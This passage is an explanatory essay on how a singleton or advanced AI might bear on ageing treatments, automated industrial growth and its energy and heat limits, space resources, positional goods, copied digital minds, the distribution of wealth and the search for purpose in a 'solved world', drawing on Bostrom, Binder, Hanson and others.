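Like painkillers, treatments for ageing don't seem to need a singleton, and they may not even need superintelligence. A narrow AI that was very good at biology might find them, and people would then have less reason to rush superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which the rate of age-related decline soon falls by 90% without superintelligence. People could then spend 50 years making superintelligence safer, and the wait would cause fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would today.

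A singleton could fund every promising trial, combine the world's medical records and make treatments available in poor countries as soon as in rich ones. It could remove bureaucratic delays, but trials would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Forcing people into trials would produce results sooner, but it would also do the kind of harm the singleton was supposed to prevent.

A world authority would be more useful for controlling when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's equations assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date, but he stresses that nobody has that much control. A leading company could pause only until its rivals caught up, perhaps within months, whereas the wait in the example is more than nine years. Countries might manage a wait that long by treaty, inspecting one another's data centres. But Bostrom also warns that a single dominant power could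 keep postponing the launch. If the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group might put it off again while the old and sick continued to die.

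## What a singleton could do about scarcity

Things can be scarce for three reasons. Food, houses and medicines are scarce because making them takes energy, materials and labour, and enough machines could make far more of them. A house on a particular beach is scarce because only a few people can live there, however rich the world becomes. Physics also limits how much energy and matter anyone can reach. A singleton could do most about the shortage of ordinary goods, though very fast growth would run into physical limits within decades.

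### Robots that build robots

A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to run it, because it can't manufacture workers. If AI systems could do all human work, robots could run the second factory and build the third. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first and robots to replace those workers later. Machines that build things from individual molecules might come last.

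Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow. The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace human workers and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Binder calculates that output would double about once a year with the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions.

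The cost of the robots hardly affects this result. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth is much slower today mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They have little reason to build many more factories, since nobody would be free to work in them.

A more detailed version, Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), allows for poorer ores and for the months it takes to build a factory. In this version, output still doubles every 0.75 to 1.2 years, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of it. These figures apply to an economy that already consists largely of mines, foundries and machine shops. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools.

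Evidence about robots points to similar speeds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that if demand rose as sharply as it has in some wars, production of well-established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, but more than two years in most Western countries.

### What could slow the doublings

Oil would run short early. Building enough equipment and infrastructure for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. Binder thinks an economy that switched to solar and nuclear power would double about every two years instead of every year.

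Copper would become a problem later. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and an economy ten times larger would have to use ore that is about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, so copper shortages would probably slow growth without stopping it.

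Better technology could speed up growth. The time an energy system takes to generate the energy used to build it limits how fast it can grow. With today's solar power, that takes about 1.6 years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs thin plastic film panels that last only a year, and estimates that such a system could double every ten days to a month. He doesn't claim the whole economy could grow that fast, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains.

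Readers of Binder's series raised two good objections. One thought the most advanced chips might be the bottleneck, because chip production is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admitted that his tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since companies would stop building car factories once people had all the cars they wanted. Others answered that arms races and grand projects can absorb any amount of output, which is true but makes the growth sound much less attractive.

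*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A person who reposted it on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because the calculation starts from AI that can do all human work at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

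Countries could start such growth without a singleton, but they might need one to slow it down. Binder points out that if one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become vastly richer. Competition would also push countries to reinvest. If two equal countries could both grow at the maximum rate, but one reinvested all its output and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A singleton, having no rivals, could let people enjoy more of the output sooner.

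### How many doublings the Sun allows

The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 9,000 times the 19 terawatts that people use now. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow 8,192-fold in thirteen years, and the economy would then need about all the sunlight reaching the Earth, including the light that now falls on oceans and forests.

| Source of energy | Compared with present use | Doublings from today |
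|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | about 300 times | 8 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,000 times | 13 |
| All the light the Sun gives off | 20 trillion times | 44 |
| 200 billion stars as bright as the Sun | 4 trillion trillion times | 82 |

The first row uses Binder's estimate that panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Halving the energy needed for every product would allow the economy only one more doubling, which takes a year at this speed. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

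Nuclear power could supply energy beyond what sunlight provides, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. After seven doublings, an economy running on nuclear power would release nearly five watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the four or so watts trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat because sunlight already warms the planet, though dark panels also absorb light that pale ground would have reflected.

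Balbi and Lingam (2024) found in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself. A thousand years of that growth amounts to about 14 doublings, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the same point in about 14 years.

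Limits like these rule out decades of yearly doubling on Earth, but they leave room for an economy many times larger than today's. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) goes too far in concluding from them that AI can't cause explosive economic growth at all. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take a little more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and suggest that everyone could have a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy.

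### What space would add

The Sun gives off more than two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. Collecting all of it would allow another 31 doublings, and machines built from asteroids could do this without warming the Earth. Heat is also hard to get rid of in space, because there is no air or water to carry it away. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that orbital data centres using gigawatts of power would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

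Beyond the solar system, growth has to slow down. If ships spread in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of their travel time, so each doubling requires that time to rise by about 26%. After 100 years of travel, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Anything that kept growing exponentially would eventually outgrow the resources that even the fastest ships could reach.

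Even fairly slow population growth would eventually bring back scarcity. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years. If each person kept using the same amount of energy, it would need the output of the whole galaxy in about 5,700 years. It couldn't reach most of that energy in time, because light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Abundance on Earth could still last a very long time, but only if the number of people or their consumption stopped growing.

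### Goods that only some people can have

The economist Fred Hirsch called goods "positional" when their value depends on how much one has compared with other people. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Similarly, a degree that impresses employers because few people have one loses that advantage if everyone gets one. Original paintings by Vermeer and houses with a certain view are scarce in a similar way, since even a perfect copy of a painting would not be the original.

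John Maynard Keynes saw in 1930 that competition for status could matter more as people became richer. He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, which would leave people working about 15 hours a week. But he thought the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable. Rich countries have since reached roughly the wealth he predicted, but most people there still work far more than 15 hours a week. Status competition is probably part of the reason, although people also buy things that Keynes never imagined, such as modern medical care.

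A singleton could make these contests less wasteful. It could tax displays of wealth, allocate access to famous places by lottery, or encourage so many different sports, arts and clubs that most people could be good at something their friends admired. It still couldn't put everyone in the top tenth. It might be able to remove the desire for rank by changing people's brains, but many people would object to losing their ambition, and a ruler's motives for doing this would be suspect because people without ambition might be easier to rule.

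### Copied minds and falling wages

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always grow until food became scarce. Bostrom (2009) explains that he was wrong about the following two centuries because economies grew faster than he expected and populations grew more slowly. People in rich countries now have few children, but Bostrom warns that this may not last. Our instincts evolved before contraception, and if some people inherit a stronger wish for children, their descendants will make up a growing share of the population. This would take a long time at the pace of human generations.

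Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines that people learn to scan a human brain and run it as a program, which he calls an "em". Suppose an em can do work worth $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who makes another copy gains $29 an hour, so people keep making copies, and wages fall as the supply of workers grows. Copying stays profitable until the wage is close to $1, when each em earns barely enough to pay for its own computing power.

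Hanson expects the economy as a whole to become enormously rich in the process, and people who owned shares or land when the copying began could live very well without working. He takes such a jump seriously in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* because growth has sped up greatly before. The human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry.

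Hanson doesn't think the copies would be miserable. Employers would mostly copy a few hundred exceptionally productive people who liked their work, and simulated food and furniture would cost almost nothing. A poor copy would work most of its waking hours, and if it couldn't pay, it would run more slowly or not at all. Anyone who prefers a vast number of modest but worthwhile lives to a few luxurious ones might even welcome this world. But the argument about wages doesn't depend on the copies enjoying their lives, and it applies equally to AI workers that weren't copied from human brains.

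### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

Bostrom describes a worse outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He divides future agents into those that spend some of their resources on things we value for their own sake, such as humour, love, art and conversation, and those that spend everything on survival and growth. Suppose the two populations start at the same size. The single-minded one doubles every year, while the other grows by 90% because it gives up a tenth of its potential growth for music and friendship. After 40 years, the single-minded agents are nearly eight times as numerous. Once they have used up the free resources, they can start competing for the rest.

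The winners might not be conscious. Bostrom imagines digital minds that replace one part of their thinking after another with more efficient modules bought from specialists. If consciousness isn't necessary for economic success, it could disappear, leaving a highly advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating traits such as love and humour, and that such a policy would need a singleton. The singleton would change which kinds of agents leave the most copies, which Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function. It might, for example, tax copying or limit how many resources single-minded agents could own. A singleton might not be needed if love or humour turned out to help agents cooperate, because competition would then favour them. Small groups can also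 survive beside larger ones if they can defend what they have.

### Other ways to limit copying

Property rights could stop copying from making everyone poor. A law could require anybody who creates a mind to give it enough money to live on indefinitely. People who made many copies would divide their own wealth among them, and their neighbours would lose nothing. This seems like the best alternative to having a ruler decide on each new mind. But somebody would have to enforce the law against agents that would profit from breaking it and might greatly outnumber the owners.

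Treaties could set the same rules in every country. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, but a small violation could grow quickly. If one secret program was copied and the number of copies doubled every year, there would be about a million after 20 years. A treaty strong enough to stop every such violation might come close to being a singleton itself.

Slow reproduction may be enough to prevent overcrowding among biological humans, even if nobody ever died. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, so the population would at most roughly double. This offers little reassurance about digital minds, because a few that eagerly copied themselves could outnumber everyone else within decades.

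The history of population control is a strong reason to be careful with the singleton solution. In 1976, the Indian government sterilised more than six million men, many of them under heavy pressure. China limited most city families to one child for more than three decades. An agency that controlled the creation of minds would have much greater power, because it could approve only minds that agreed with it. After a few generations it might face no opposition and believe that it ruled by consent. General rules about endowments would be safer than case-by-case permission, but a singleton could change those rules.

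### Who would own the plenty

Some people can go without even when the world produces enough for everyone. Farms already grow more than enough food to feed the world, but the United Nations estimated that about 670 million people went hungry in 2024.

If full automation let the economy double ten times, it would be about a thousand times its present size, and 1% of its output would be about ten times what the world produces now. That is close to Binder's estimate of what it would take to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. A tax of about 1% of output could therefore end poverty, even if the owners of the machines kept almost everything else.

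The owners would also have less reason to agree to the tax. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with oil money can already ignore their people, and robots could put every government in that position. Workers would lose the power to strike. People would have to secure their share before this happened, for example through public ownership of part of the machinery or a legal right to a fixed fraction of output.

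Timing matters even more in space. If a company or country could claim whatever it reached first, and the number of its machines doubled every year, a short lead might let it claim most of the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races for resources beyond the Earth among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion. A singleton could divide these resources before anyone reached them, but it could also keep them all for itself, and no court could make it share them.

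### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if all of this went well and they lived in a "solved world", where technology is as good as it can get and society is just and peaceful. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since children and many retired people live happily without jobs. Bostrom is more interested in what he calls deep redundancy, where even unpaid effort loses its point. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brains. A robot might even look after their children better than they could.

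Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure, appreciate beauty, and do things they enjoy for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in a game. A golfer has to hit the ball into the hole with a club, because carrying it there by hand wouldn't be golf. Some purposes might remain without being invented. A machine can't take your place if your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, or if a tradition requires people to perform a ceremony themselves.

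Sceptics can draw on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argues that a meaningful life involves actively engaging in projects that are worthwhile in themselves. Winning at golf may not be worthwhile enough to build a life around. The philosopher Bernard Suits took the opposite view in *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that playing games is what people in utopia would do. Ordinary life gives both sides some support. Many people care deeply about sport, and about chess even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But few would say that a game mattered as much to them as raising a child or curing a patient.

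People who live for a thousand years might also get bored. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become tedious for anyone who kept the same character. In Bostrom's solved world, people could change their brains so that they never felt bored. But someone who was fascinated for centuries by counting blades of grass would still seem to have lost something, even if she disagreed.

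The book also assumes that people have already solved the political problems. Hanson's copied minds would have plenty to do because they would have to work to stay alive. People would have time to worry about purpose only if something had limited the competition and shared out the wealth. A singleton that had done both could leave some problems for people to solve themselves, which might be kind if the problem were an unfinished mathematical proof but would be hard to justify if it were a disease.
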